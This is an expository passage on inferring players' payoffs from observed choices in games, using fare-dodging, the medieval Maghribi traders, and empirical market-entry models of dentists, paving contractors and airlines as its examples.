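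The second theory is social systems game theory, which Burns and colleagues have been developing since the 1970s. Its players calculate imperfectly but know a great deal about families, markets, workplaces and other institutions. They determine their actions in three ways. They may follow a rule, role or ritual, as when a passenger buys a ticket out of habit. They may choose among given alternatives according to some principle, such as maximising a payoff, as when a passenger weighs the fare against the fine. Or they may construct a new alternative to suit a value or guideline, as when a passenger sets up the first group chat about inspectors.

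The theory also distinguishes closed games, whose rules are fixed, from open games, in which players can change the rules, their roles or the options. Outsiders sometimes have this power too. Buckley and Burns analysed the prisoner's dilemma as a three-player game because the district attorney sets up the choice the two prisoners face.

Records could show roughly how many people follow rules. If the operator announces a week without checks and dodging rises from 20% to 50%, half the passengers still pay even though they can't be fined. That fits rule-following, though some of them may pay because they would feel bad about dodging. With records from many operators, a researcher could also estimate when operators tend to change the fine. New options are harder to account for, since a model cannot give a probability to an action that isn't on its list.

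Defenders of the theory reply that classical game theorists assume people are consistent and have equal power, while the theory treats both as empirical questions. This is an advantage when choosing a model. But the three categories can describe any action after the event, so data can count against the model only if the researcher has predicted who will follow a rule and who will calculate.

Stolz's *Social Games* moves further from economics, describing nearly all of social life, from a chat between neighbours to a presidential election, as games with players, goals, resources and rules. Some rules govern how players act, and others define what something counts as, such as which piece of paper is a valid ticket. Stolz rejects payoff tables, strict rationality and equilibrium, so there is nothing in the theory to estimate directly. He offers it as a guide to asking questions and building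 smaller models that researchers can then test, and he asks readers to judge it by its usefulness.

He distinguishes the goal of a game from a player's motive for playing it, which is useful when estimating payoffs. The goal of chess is checkmate, but a player's motive may be to pass the time with a friend. Likewise, an inspector's goal is to catch dodgers, but the motive may be a bonus or a quiet shift. Payoffs have to reflect motives, so a researcher who infers payoffs from the official goal may overestimate how much inspectors value catching dodgers.

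### The Maghribi traders

Scholars have long disagreed about almost every item on the checklist for the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the Muslim West who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Old Cairo could save a lot of money by having an agent in Palermo sell his goods, but the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), the economist Avner Greif used historical records and a simple game to explain why merchants could still employ agents overseas.

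The records come from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded writings that might contain the name of God. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) counts 818 published documents about known traders. Most are letters between merchants and agents, but 55 are accounts and 26 are court documents. He got the idea for the model from letters in which agents worried about what traders in general would say of them.

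In the game, a merchant decides each period whether to keep his agent or hire another. All agents are equally inclined to cheat, and a pairing may end for outside reasons such as bankruptcy. The merchant keeps his agent honest by paying more than the agent could earn elsewhere, so the agent would lose income if he were replaced.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can steal 20 but then loses his position. An agent with a clean record can expect ten more periods of work on average, because other merchants will hire him if his present one goes bankrupt. Extra pay of 2 per period is then enough to keep him honest. A known cheat who finds a position can expect only four periods, because nobody will hire him once it ends, so he needs an extra 5 per period. Merchants avoid the cheat because he is more expensive to keep honest. They need not think he has a worse character, and nobody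 has to punish a merchant who hires him.

If everyone instead believes that only the cheated merchant will react, the cheat has the same prospects as any other agent and costs the same to hire, so uninvolved merchants have no reason to avoid him. Either belief can sustain itself, so we cannot tell from the payoffs alone which one the Maghribis held. Greif argues that they held the first, which he calls collectivist, while twelfth-century Genoese traders were closer to the second and relied more on courts.

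Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, think Greif has the wrong game. On their reading, the traders had another option, since they could and did use both Jewish and Muslim courts. The traders also worked with Muslims, so the group of players was not closed. News travelled too slowly (two brothers in Algeria once wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died) and was too often disputed for a whole community to act on it.

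Much of the argument concerns five cases from the letters. In a letter from 1055, Abun ben Zedaka of Jerusalem complained that people were accusing him of taking a Maghribi gentleman's money. Greif had written that merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with Abun. Edwards and Ogilvie print most of the letter and find that the rumours had reached three places at most 315 miles apart. Only one merchant had stopped replying, and he was doing business with Abun again within four years. Edwards and Ogilvie also think the accusation came before a court of law. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, means a hall where people gather, and that Abun wrote in another letter that nobody would go into business with him. Greif is less convincing on Sicily, where he has to suppose that the man who received the letter in Alexandria passed the news to relatives.

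In another case, Khalluf ben Musa of Palermo sold a colleague's pepper cheaply and then got a better price for his own. He shared the gain, although according to Greif he had no legal duty to do so and was planning to limit their dealings. Greif infers that he was protecting his name among other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to part without trouble, and point to a later lawsuit between the two. Greif answers that the lawsuit came 12 years later and concerned something else. But Khalluf also wrote in his letter that he would never have entered the partnership if he had listened to what people said, which fits the model badly.

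A handful of letters cannot show how common a practice was, so Greif also derives predictions that he can check by counting. An outsider who doesn't expect other Maghribis to hire him has less to lose by cheating, so merchants should rarely use outsiders as agents. About 2% of the agents in Greif's sample were Muslims. In Genoa, outsiders handled at least 18% of the value that traders sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. The model also implies that merchants make safer agents, because other traders can withhold money from them if they cheat. Greif finds that 71% of Maghribi traders acted as both merchant and agent, compared with 21% in Genoa.

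These differences are large and are better evidence than the five cases, but there are other possible explanations. Edwards and Ogilvie mention that Jewish law forbade partnerships with non-Jews, which could also have kept the number of Muslim agents down. However, Greif finds business ties between faiths in at least 16 of 159 legal documents written in Arabic, though only one of them related to long-distance trade. The Genoese figure for outsiders comes from registers of contracts rather than private letters, so the type of record may account for some of the gap.

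Greif's claim has also become harder to refute. In his early definition, which Edwards and Ogilvie quote, members of the coalition employed only other members. By 2012 he was instead predicting that members would rarely employ outsiders, and he treated a few exceptions as normal. That is reasonable, but he does not say how many exceptions would refute his claim.

The economic historian Gregory Clark raised a similar worry about Greif's later book on institutions, in a review that Pollock quotes in *Is Game Theory of Any Value for the Historical Analysis of Institutions?* Clark regarded the 1993 article as a classic because it seemed to explain an institution by self-interest alone. In the book, Greif added esteem, fairness and norms, and concluded that there were too many possible equilibria to predict institutions in advance. Clark objected that with so many free elements the theory could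 no longer be tested. He thought matching a case to an equilibrium was a good way to find hypotheses, but that the analysis should not end there. Greif had himself warned in the book that a model is not right merely because it reproduces the behaviour, and he used his counts to try to go further. They partly meet Clark's objection, since they could have contradicted the model.

*Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (Harbord, 2006) revises an earlier model in which extra pay keeps agents honest. That model does not easily explain why traders often served each other as agents without pay. Harbord added long-term partnerships to the game, and the revised model predicts unpaid service. It also allows a trader who has cheated to return to business after paying compensation.

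The two sides are now closer than their language suggests. Edwards and Ogilvie accept in the published version of their paper that some traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped enforce contracts. Greif says he never denied that the traders used courts. They still disagree about how many uninvolved merchants would refuse to hire a cheat. Settling that would require knowing whom those merchants hired before and after an accusation, which the surviving letters show in only a few cases.

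## What observed choices can and cannot reveal about payoffs

Even a researcher who knows which game people are playing and has unlimited records of their choices may be unable to determine their payoffs. Econometricians call this the problem of identification. Data of a given kind identify a quantity if an unlimited amount would fix its value, and partially identify it if an unlimited amount would only narrow it down to a set of possible values.

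### Working back from the tram records

In the tram records, inspectors checked 10% of trips and passengers dodged the fare on 20%. These rates implied that being caught is ten times as bad as paying the fare, and that a catch is worth five times the cost of a check. Both results assume that the players are in equilibrium and that the payoffs take a particular form, for instance that paying feels the same whether or not an inspector turns up.

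To see what the records show without those assumptions, treat all four of the passenger's payoffs as unknown. Let L be the amount by which paying beats dodging when there is a check, and G the amount by which dodging beats paying when there is none. The passenger is willing to mix only if

0.1 × L = 0.9 × G,

so L is nine times G. In the original table, L is 20 − 2 = 18 and G is 2. By the same reasoning, the inspector gains four times as much from checking a dodger as he loses from checking someone who has paid.

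The researcher learns only these two ratios. A fare of 1 with a fine of 10 would lead to the same inspection rate as a fare of 2 with a fine of 20. Passengers may also hate meeting inspectors, but subtracting 3 from the passenger's payoff whenever there is a check, with or without a ticket, leaves L unchanged. An operator therefore can't learn from these records whether passengers would be happier with fewer checks.

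Even the signs of the payoffs are undetermined. A passenger who enjoyed paying the fare, and enjoyed being fined ten times as much, would also be willing to mix at an inspection rate of 10%. The researcher has to rule this out by assumption, though the assumption is safe. The table full of zeros also still fits, since it makes both L and G zero. *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2018) excludes this case by requiring strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by switching. This requirement works only when players don't mix, since a player who mixes must be indifferent.

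When players don't mix, the researcher gets inequalities instead of ratios. Suppose that on a night line inspectors never check and passengers never pay. Then, when there is no check, passengers must like dodging at least as much as paying. If a check costs 1, a catch must be worth at most 1 to the inspector. The fine could be any size, because nobody has to pay it.

Changing the available options can reveal more about payoffs. Barman and colleagues study records in which players sometimes have only some of their usual actions available. If the operator orders a check on every tram for a month and passengers pay, they evidently prefer paying to being caught. If they paid in one such month and dodged in another, no fixed payoffs could make both choices strictly best.

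### The set of payoffs that fit

The researcher can report every payoff table that fits the observed choices instead of picking one. Computer scientists study this problem under the name inverse game theory, which Barbara and colleagues trace to two papers. In *Computational Rationalization* (2011), Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell recovered a set of compatible payoffs for players who may coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. They then used the set to predict behaviour, assuming as little as possible beyond the data. In *Inverse Game Theory* (2015), Kuleshov and Schrijvers asked how hard it is to compute payoffs that explain an observed equilibrium.

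Barbara and colleagues ask how much data it takes to estimate the whole set. They count how often each player takes each action, treat these frequencies as the true probabilities, and keep every payoff table for which those frequencies would be an equilibrium.

On the night line, a tiny difference in behaviour can imply very different payoffs. If passengers never pay, dodging must be at least as good as paying. If they pay on one trip in a million, they must be exactly indifferent between the two, so losing the fare must not matter to them. A log of several thousand trips would almost certainly look the same in both cases. Barbara and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no fixed amount of data can guarantee a good estimate of the payoffs.

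A guarantee is possible if players who use an action at all use it with at least some minimum probability π. For two players with n actions each, the number of observations needed is then roughly proportional to

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here payoffs lie between −1 and 1, ε is the permitted distance between the estimated set and the true one, and δ is the permitted chance that the distance exceeds ε. The first term reflects the data needed to find out which actions the players use. If π is 1%, for example, about 300 trips give a 95% chance of seeing a rare action at least once. The second term reflects the data needed to measure the frequencies accurately, and it quadruples when ε is halved. No other method could need substantially less data in the worst case.

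The researcher can also drop the minimum probability and assume only an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount α by switching. When ε is small, the number of observations needed is roughly proportional to (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α), so halving α doubles the number needed. A larger α requires fewer observations, but more payoffs are then consistent with the observed behaviour. Suppose the fare counts as 2 and passengers may lose up to 0.1 per trip on average by choosing badly. With the tram line's rates, the fine could then feel like a loss of anything from 18.75 to 25.

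These results assume that the players choose independently and keep to the same probabilities throughout. More data brings the estimated set closer to the true one but does not shrink the true set, so the researcher would still know only the ratio of L to G, however many trips they observed.

If play is still changing, the researcher needs a different assumption. *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games* (Maddux, Pagan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each new action is roughly an improvement on the player's last one, given what the others were just doing. The method finds all the payoffs that minimise the largest violation of this assumption. The paper applies it to the advertising budgets of Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which the companies kept adjusting in response to each other.

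### Payoffs and beliefs

The tram calculation assumes that passengers know the inspection rate. For passengers to be willing to mix, the fine must feel like 40 to them if they believe the rate is 5%, or like 10 if they believe it is 20%, and the records are the same in both cases.

To separate beliefs from payoffs, researchers often use an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some observed factor directly affects one player's payoff but not the other's. The inspectors' overtime pay might be such a factor, because it affects how much they mind checking but gives passengers no direct reason to pay or dodge the fare. If passengers respond to it, they must be expecting a different number of checks.

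Suppose overtime pay differs between three lines, and inspectors check 5%, 10% and 15% of trips. Passengers also have private reasons for paying or dodging, such as being short of cash, so the share who dodge rises gradually as dodging becomes more attractive. The researcher assumes how widely these reasons vary and uses the share who dodge on each line to work out that dodging beats paying by an average of 1 on the first line, 0 on the second and −0.5 on the third. If passengers knew the true inspection rates, each increase of 5 percentage points would reduce this average by the same amount. It falls by 1 and then by only 0.5, so passengers on at least one line must be mistaken about the inspection rate.

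If a survey shows that passengers on the first two lines estimate the inspection rate correctly, the researcher can work out how they value the fine and the fare. Raising the rate by 5 percentage points makes dodging worse by 1, so the fine must feel like a loss of 20 and the fare like a loss of 2. Passengers on the third line must then expect checks on 12.5% of trips, not 15%.

*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) proves that, in games that unfold over time, an exclusion restriction is enough to test whether beliefs are correct. With good estimates of beliefs at two values of the excluded factor, the researcher can recover all the beliefs and payoffs. The paper also studies how many outlets McDonald's and Burger King opened in the UK and, according to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), finds significant evidence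 that Burger King's beliefs were biased. Assuming correct beliefs made competition between the chains look considerably less important than it was. This makes sense because a firm that misjudges its rival's plans will respond weakly to them, and a researcher could easily take the weak response as a sign that the rival has little effect on the firm's profits.

Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, notes that researchers can sometimes estimate a firm's revenue separately from data on prices and quantities, so they have less to infer from its choices. He also notes that biased beliefs are more likely in new markets and after changes in regulation, and cites studies of American telecommunications and British electricity. Assuming correct beliefs is therefore presumably safer in established markets with stable regulation.

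The excluded factor also has to change the other player's behaviour enough to be useful. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, consider a firm whose only rival is either in the market or out of it. The firm's choices depend on its payoff averaged over what the rival might do. If the payoffs can take any form, the researcher needs to see at least three different patterns of rival behaviour to recover them. Entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 would technically be enough, but only with an enormous sample. With a single rival, reducing the variation to a tenth means the researcher needs about a hundred times as much data.

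Liu and Lin found this problem in data on American and Southwest airlines. Southwest was active 95.4% of the time on the routes where both appear, so the data held little evidence of how American would value Southwest's absence. Even the best-measured effect that depended on the rival had a margin of uncertainty about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour.

### Payoffs and precision

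Models that allow for mistakes raise another problem. In the most common one, the logit model, choices depend on the difference in payoffs multiplied by precision, written λ, which measures how strongly choices follow payoffs:

log(share who dodge / share who pay) = λ × (payoff from dodging − payoff from paying).

If inspectors check 5% of trips, the average payoff from dodging the fare is 1 higher than from paying it. With a precision of 1, 73% of passengers dodge. But 73% would also dodge if the payoff difference were 0.1 and the precision were 10. The share who dodge therefore can't distinguish careful passengers with little at stake from careless passengers with a lot at stake.

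A change in a known stake can separate the two. Suppose the fare rises by 0.50, the inspection rate stays at 5%, and dodging rises from 73% to 82%. The left-hand side of the equation has risen by about 0.5, so the precision is about 1. This works only if passengers value money at a constant rate and do not expect more checks than before.

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) estimate payoffs and precision together in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. They treat each payoff as a weighted sum of known features and assume they know the overall size of the weights. The solution is then unique if the features vary enough for each weight to have its own effect on choices and the players do not choose completely at random. The method first estimates the weights multiplied by the precision, then uses the known size to separate the two.

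In simulations, the average error in the weights was 0.12. A standard method had an error of 0.50 when it assumed twice the true precision and 1.04 when it assumed half. This comparison favours the new method, which was given the true size of the weights. If the assumed size is wrong by a factor of two, the estimated precision will be too. The relative weights will still be right, and they are all that the choices can reveal without such an assumption.

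Researchers can also allow for errors without estimating precision. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) add up how much each player could have gained by changing only their own observed action, then choose the payoffs that minimise this total. Setting every payoff to zero would make the total zero, so the researcher has to fix the scale, for instance by requiring the weights to be positive and add up to 1.

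Feik and colleagues tested the method on simulated competition between 20 firms in 7 markets. They compared it with an established method, which looks for payoffs under which small changes in output would not raise any firm's profit. Both predicted behaviour almost perfectly when the data were accurate. Once random errors reached about 5% of the firms' output, the established method's predictions became much worse, and adding more noisy data worsened them further, while the new method's predictions deteriorated slowly. However, the simulated errors were not biased in any direction, unlike those in a ticket log that misses every fare dodger who gets off in time. Feik and colleagues also warn that a model can predict perfectly with the wrong payoffs. Their guarantee about prediction may not hold if the game has several equilibria.

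### Payoffs and equilibrium selection

In the textbook stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to go after the stag, and also for both to chase hares. Suppose everyone hunts stags in one village and hares in the next. People in the two villages may have the same tastes, and those in the second may chase hares only because their neighbours do. A researcher who overlooks the second equilibrium will conclude instead that they like hare more. Their behaviour implies that a hare is worth at least as much to them as hunting the stag alone, but it puts no limit on how much they value a shared stag.

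People who move between the villages could again help separate expectations from tastes, although they may not be typical. Observing the same players in both equilibria is also useful. Barman and colleagues show that if two players sometimes settle on one strict equilibrium and sometimes on another, and each player acts differently in the two, their interests can't be completely opposed.

Without such data, the researcher could assume how people select an equilibrium, for instance that they settle on the one that is best for everyone. In the second village, this would imply that a shared stag is worth no more than a hare, which may be false. A more cautious researcher would use only the inequalities that hold whichever equilibrium people play, and accept a set of possible payoffs.

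Mistaken beliefs can make payoffs even harder to infer. Aguirregabiria notes that two firms may expect different equilibria. If one hunter waits for the stag while the other chases a hare, a researcher who assumes equilibrium will conclude that the first hunter likes waiting alone at least as much as catching a hare. Asking the hunters what they had expected would correct this error.

### Whether payoffs are revealed preferences

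All these methods treat payoffs as something behind people's choices that the researcher tries to recover. The game theorist Ken Binmore rejects this picture and argues that payoffs are revealed preferences. In his view, the theorist gives one action a higher payoff than another because the player would choose it, so it makes no sense to say that the player chose it because its payoff was higher. This view is attractive because the theorist doesn't have to guess what goes on in people's heads.

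Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues that choices in a game cannot define the payoffs of that same game. One reason is that a researcher sees only what happens in equilibrium. The more fundamental reason is that no player can choose freely among the outcomes, because each outcome also depends on what the other players do.

Lehtinen borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. His payoff is 3 if she accepts, 2 if he says nothing and 1 if she refuses. She would rather refuse, so he says nothing. His silence doesn't mean he would rather stay single than marry her. He also never gets to choose between acceptance and refusal, so no choice of his could reveal which he prefers.

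The best reply is that payoffs describe what players would choose if they knew what the others were doing. For example, Darcy would propose if he knew Elizabeth would accept. Lehtinen finds this reading sensible, but objects that these choices are hypothetical, so we cannot use them to find anyone's actual payoffs.

That objection seems too strong, because researchers can sometimes arrange the choice. Barman and colleagues describe earlier work by Sprumont, who assumed that the researcher also observes each player when everybody else has only one available action. Checking every tram for a month would come close to this for passengers. Barman and colleagues also argue that nobody can observe payoffs directly, so economists who want to predict behaviour can only ask which behaviour some set of payoffs would explain.

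Still, a choice that a researcher has arranged may differ from the one in the game. Lehtinen discusses the economist Amartya Sen's example of a person who will take an apple from a bowl of two but politely leaves the last one. To describe this choice correctly, the researcher has to know about etiquette. Similarly, a passenger who happily dodges fares when inspectors are around might feel bad about it if the operator had announced a week without checks and asked everyone to pay anyway. Payoffs measured in that week would not apply to an ordinary one.

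Lehtinen accepts estimating payoffs from behaviour but rejects the idea that researchers can do so without psychological assumptions, of which equilibrium is one.

Lehtinen's view is more useful for estimation because it allows interviews and fieldwork to count as evidence about payoffs. Lehtinen imagines a man who loathes milk but drinks two glasses as a guest because he has heard that refusing would be very rude. Someone who knew only what he drank would expect him to drink milk at home.

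## Estimating payoffs on the assumption of equilibrium

Economists who assume equilibrium have most often estimated payoffs for firms deciding whether to enter a market. Unlike the tram game, entry games often have several equilibria, and much of the work on estimating them deals with this difficulty.

### Entry into small towns

*Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1991) studies how competition changes as more firms enter a market. Profits would show this, but they are hard to measure because many business costs are intangible. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare explains that Bresnahan and Reiss used entry instead because anyone can see it, and chose isolated small towns because they provide enough separate markets for statistical analysis. The data covered five retail and professional industries, including dentists, plumbers and tyre dealers.

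In an entry game, a firm enters a town if that pays, given who else enters. If a town has two dentists, it must be able to support two but not three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running a practice costs 100,000 a year and a lone dentist earns 100 per resident before that cost. A town then needs 1,000 residents to support one dentist. If a second dentist had no effect on prices, 2,000 residents would support two. If competition cuts earnings to 80 per resident, two dentists need 2,500. A researcher who sees second dentists appear at about 2,500 residents can infer, without price data, that competition cuts earnings per resident by a fifth.

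The inference depends on costs being the same in towns of different sizes. If rents are higher in larger towns, so that a practice costs 125,000 a year in a town of 2,500, the second dentist would appear at the same population even if prices did not fall.

Bresnahan and Reiss, quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), report that almost all of the change in competitive conduct came with the second or third firm. Once a market had three to five firms, another entrant had little effect on conduct.

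### When the model allows more than one outcome

Researchers often want to know which firms enter, not just how many. Suppose firms A and B are each deciding whether to enter the same town. A firm earns 0 if it stays out, and if it enters it earns a random amount, called a shock, minus 1 if the other firm also enters. Each shock is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. Both firms know both shocks, but the researcher observes neither.

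In a quarter of towns both shocks are negative and neither firm enters. In another quarter only A's shock is positive, so only A enters, and in a third quarter only B's is positive, so only B enters. In the remaining quarter both shocks are positive, and the town can support either firm but not both. If A's shock is 0.6 and B's is 0.3, A entering alone is an equilibrium because B would lose 0.7 by joining, and B entering alone is also an equilibrium because A would lose 0.4 by joining.

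Exactly one firm therefore enters in 3/4 of all towns, but A alone enters in between 1/4 and 1/2 of all towns, depending on how many of the contested towns it gets. Because the model does not give the outcome "A alone" a single probability, the researcher can't simply look for the payoffs that make the observed outcomes most likely.

A wrong guess about which firm gets the contested towns can lead to wrong payoff estimates. If A gets them all, perhaps because it was first in the region, it serves half of all towns and B serves a quarter. A researcher who assumes that the firms split the contested towns evenly expects each to serve 3/8 of all towns, and will wrongly conclude that A has lower costs.

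One remedy is to count entrants and ignore which firms they are. Suppose the researcher wants to estimate how much a rival's presence costs a firm, and sees both firms in 4% of towns. Both enter only if both shocks exceed that cost. Each shock must therefore exceed it 20% of the time, which makes the cost 0.6. This estimate is correct whichever firm gets the contested towns.

Counting works, however, only if the researcher knows that the firms harm each other. If they benefit from each other's presence, as neighbouring shops might, there may be one equilibrium where both enter and another where neither does. The researcher also has to rule out mixed strategies. If both shocks are 0.5, it is an equilibrium for each firm to enter half the time, and then both enter in a quarter of such towns.

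Counting firms also fails when they differ enough. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, describe a market that could support either one large firm or two small ones. This happens if, for example, the large firm makes money only when it is alone, and the small firms can make money alongside each other but not alongside the large one.

### Assuming or estimating a selection rule

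A researcher can also complete the model with a rule for selecting an equilibrium. In their early study of couples' decisions about work, Bjorn and Vuong assumed that the equilibrium is selected at random. Such a rule makes estimation straightforward, but a wrong rule can bias the estimates.

Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, instead estimated the rule together with the payoffs. They describe each equilibrium by a few features, such as whether it gives the highest joint profit. Each feature has a weight, and the probability that the players select an equilibrium is

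exp(sum of its weights) / (the same quantity added up over all the equilibria).

Suppose that two equilibria differ only in that one has the highest joint profit. The players select that equilibrium 73% of the time if this feature has a weight of 1, and half of the time if it has a weight of 0.

Bajari and colleagues applied the method to 414 paving contracts that California's transport department awarded in 1999 and 2000, worth $1.3 billion in total. Contractors who discussed their bids with each other would have risked prosecution, so it is reasonable to assume they decided independently whether to bid. Computing every equilibrium for all 271 firms that bid was impossible, so the study models the decisions of the four largest and takes the others' as given.

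Bajari and colleagues compared bids across contracts to estimate what each large firm could expect to earn against any combination of the other three. They then needed the decisions about whether to bid only to estimate the cost of preparing a bid and the weights in the selection rule. Distance helped them estimate these, because asphalt is expensive to haul and a site that is close to one firm may be far from another. But a rival's distance also affects a firm's own profit, since a nearby rival bids lower. That matters less here than in most entry studies because the profits were estimated from the bids.

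The weight on joint profit was 6.4, which makes an equilibrium with the highest joint profit several hundred times as likely as an otherwise identical one. The firms also tended to avoid an equilibrium when another would have been better for all of them. Bajari and colleagues take these results as a sign of tacit collusion. That is plausible, but tacit collusion normally depends on meeting the same rivals again, and the model treats every contract as a separate game. They also conclude that firms favoured mixed equilibria, but the evidence for this is weak because the 95% confidence interval for the weight on mixed equilibria includes zero.

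The estimated cost of preparing a bid ranged from about $23,000 for Granite Construction, which bid on 59% of the contracts, to about $235,000 for M.C.M. Construction, which bid on 1.4%. An industry handbook puts the usual cost at about 1% of the bid, which is $32,000 for the average winning bid of $3.2 million. Granite's figure is close to this, and M.C.M.'s is about seven times as high. The model can explain why a firm rarely bids on jobs that look profitable only by a high cost of bidding, so it would estimate a high cost even for a firm that rarely bids because it mostly does other kinds of work.

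An estimated selection rule lets researchers simulate the game under new conditions. But de Paula warns that the rule is more likely than payoffs to change with policy, since anything that draws attention to one equilibrium can make people expect it and so play it. For example, if California began to investigate bidding patterns, the firms might stop coordinating on the most profitable equilibrium even though their costs had not changed.

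### Accepting a range of answers

Without an assumption about selection, the data may give only a range of estimates. Suppose that firm A has an unknown advantage, a, which adds equally to its profit in every town, and that A alone serves half of the towns. The estimate of a is 0 if A gets every contested town, 0.5 if B gets them all, and somewhere in between if the firms divide them.

Other outcomes may narrow the range. Selection doesn't affect the share of towns that neither firm enters, which would be 25% if a were 0 and 12.5% if a were 0.5, so counting the empty towns would determine a in this small game. In larger games, as de Paula points out, most outcomes may be one of several possible equilibria, so the researcher often has to accept a range.

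Tamer worked out this approach for two players, and Ciliberto and Tamer extended it to airlines. For any set of payoffs, they calculate how often a given outcome would be the only equilibrium and how often it would be an equilibrium at all. The outcome's true frequency must lie between these two, so they keep the payoffs for which each outcome's observed frequency does lie between them. The method allows airlines to settle on different equilibria on different routes, for any reason.

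This allowed a competitor's effect on profits to depend on which airline the competitor was. Large airlines such as American, Delta and United affected their competitors' profits differently from Southwest and other low-cost carriers. An airline also reduced its competitors' profits more if it served many routes from the airports concerned. Earlier theory had predicted this, since an airline with a large presence at an airport may keep flying a route at a loss, presumably because the route brings in passengers for its other flights.

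Ciliberto and Tamer also predicted that airlines would serve more routes from Dallas Love airport if Congress repealed the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted competition there. Such predictions can be made without a selection rule, but they may be ranges too. If the range is wide, an official making a decision may prefer to use a selection rule that is only roughly right.

The fares researchers observe also depend on entry. In *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets*, Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer estimated entry and pricing together and found that ignoring airlines' choice of routes biases estimates of how strongly passengers respond to fares. This makes sense if airlines choose routes partly for reasons researchers can't see, such as unusually strong demand.

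Computing the range used to be slow. Koh (2022), in *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information*, mentions a study of exporters in which Ciliberto and Tamer's procedure took a week. Koh's shortcut uses the fact that an outcome cannot happen more often than it is an equilibrium. In the example without the advantage a, "A alone" is an equilibrium if A's shock is positive and B prefers to stay out when A is in. The first condition holds half of the time and the second always holds, so A alone can serve at most 1/2 × 1 of the towns. With logit shocks, which have a particular bell-shaped distribution, the same multiplication gives a simple formula for games of any size. Koh reanalysed two published datasets, including one on airlines, in less than five minutes each on a laptop. The shortcut requires a stronger assumption about the shocks. When players have more than two actions, the formula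 also leaves out some of the available information, so the range may be wider than necessary.

### Private information and the two-step method

So far, each firm has known the other's shock as well as its own. Under private information, a firm knows only its own shock and has to respond to how likely its rival is to enter. In the two-step method, the researcher first estimates that likelihood by measuring how often each firm enters each kind of town, then finds the payoffs that best explain one firm's choices, given how often its rival enters. The researcher never has to solve the game. If the game has several equilibria, the measured rates show which one the firms are playing, provided that they play the same one in all similar towns.

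Suppose a rival enters 20% of the towns far from its depot and 70% of those near it. The towns are otherwise alike, and our firm has its own suppliers, so the distance to the depot affects only the rival's costs, which is the exclusion restriction. Our firm enters 60% of the far towns and 40% of the near ones.

With logit shocks, the logarithm of a firm's odds of entering equals its expected payoff from entry, not counting the shock. Write b for our firm's base payoff, which is what it expects without a rival, and c for the loss that a rival causes. The odds of entry are 60 to 40 in the far towns and 40 to 60 in the near towns, so

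0.405 = b − 0.2c
−0.405 = b − 0.7c.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.81 = 0.5c, so c is 1.62. Either line then gives b = 0.73. Without rivals, our firm's odds of entry would be exp(0.73) to 1, so it would enter 67% of towns. If the rival were certain to enter, our firm would enter 29%.

As in the tram example, converting these payoffs into money requires a known stake, such as a licence fee that differs between towns. The estimates are also less exact than they look. If the rates came from 100 towns of each kind, a 95% interval for c would run from roughly 0.4 to 2.8.

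We could test the model on a third group of towns, those at a middling distance. If the rival enters 45% of them, the model predicts that our firm will enter 50%. The method also assumes that firms know how often their rivals enter, which may not be true in a new market.

Fieldwork can help researchers choose between private and complete information. In the near towns, both firms enter 28% of the time under private information, and some of them lose money as a result. Under complete information, with mixed strategies ruled out, no firm regrets entering. If shop owners often say that they would have stayed away had they known who else was coming, private information is the better assumption. Complete information may be more realistic for long-established airline routes, where competitors have had years to observe each other.

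Both assumptions imply that a firm knows its own profit. Jeong (2025) does not assume this in *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*. An airline doesn't know the demand for a route before it sells tickets, but it can pay to find out more. In the model, each airline decides how much to learn by weighing the benefit of a better decision against the cost of the information.

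Jeong applied a two-step method to 7,882 American airline markets from 2010, treating the low-cost carriers as one player and all other airlines as the other. The low-cost carriers served 23% of the markets and the others 77%. A low-cost competitor reduced the other airlines' payoff from entry, but competition from the other airlines had no clear effect on the low-cost carriers' payoff. The low-cost carriers also appeared to acquire less information, which Jeong thinks fits their focus on keeping costs down. However, Jeong inferred this difference from entry decisions, without any record of what the airlines spent on research.

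Jeong's model fits the data better than the older model, in which airlines automatically know their own profits. Most of its estimated effects of market size and airport presence are about a quarter as large. Jeong suggests that the older model may overstate these effects. But an airline that knows little about its own shock will respond more strongly to what it does know, so smaller effects can lead to the same entry rates. Comparing effects within each model is therefore safer. Relative to the effect of airport presence, the damage that low-cost carriers do to other airlines is more than twice as large in Jeong's model as in the older one.

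### Decisions over time

Entry models of this kind treat the firms in a town as if they had all just decided to enter. But two towns of the same size may have different numbers of firms because one used to be larger. If opening a shop costs 5 and an open shop earns 0.1 a year, its owner will stay open, but nobody will open a new one. A static model has to explain both decisions with the same payoff.

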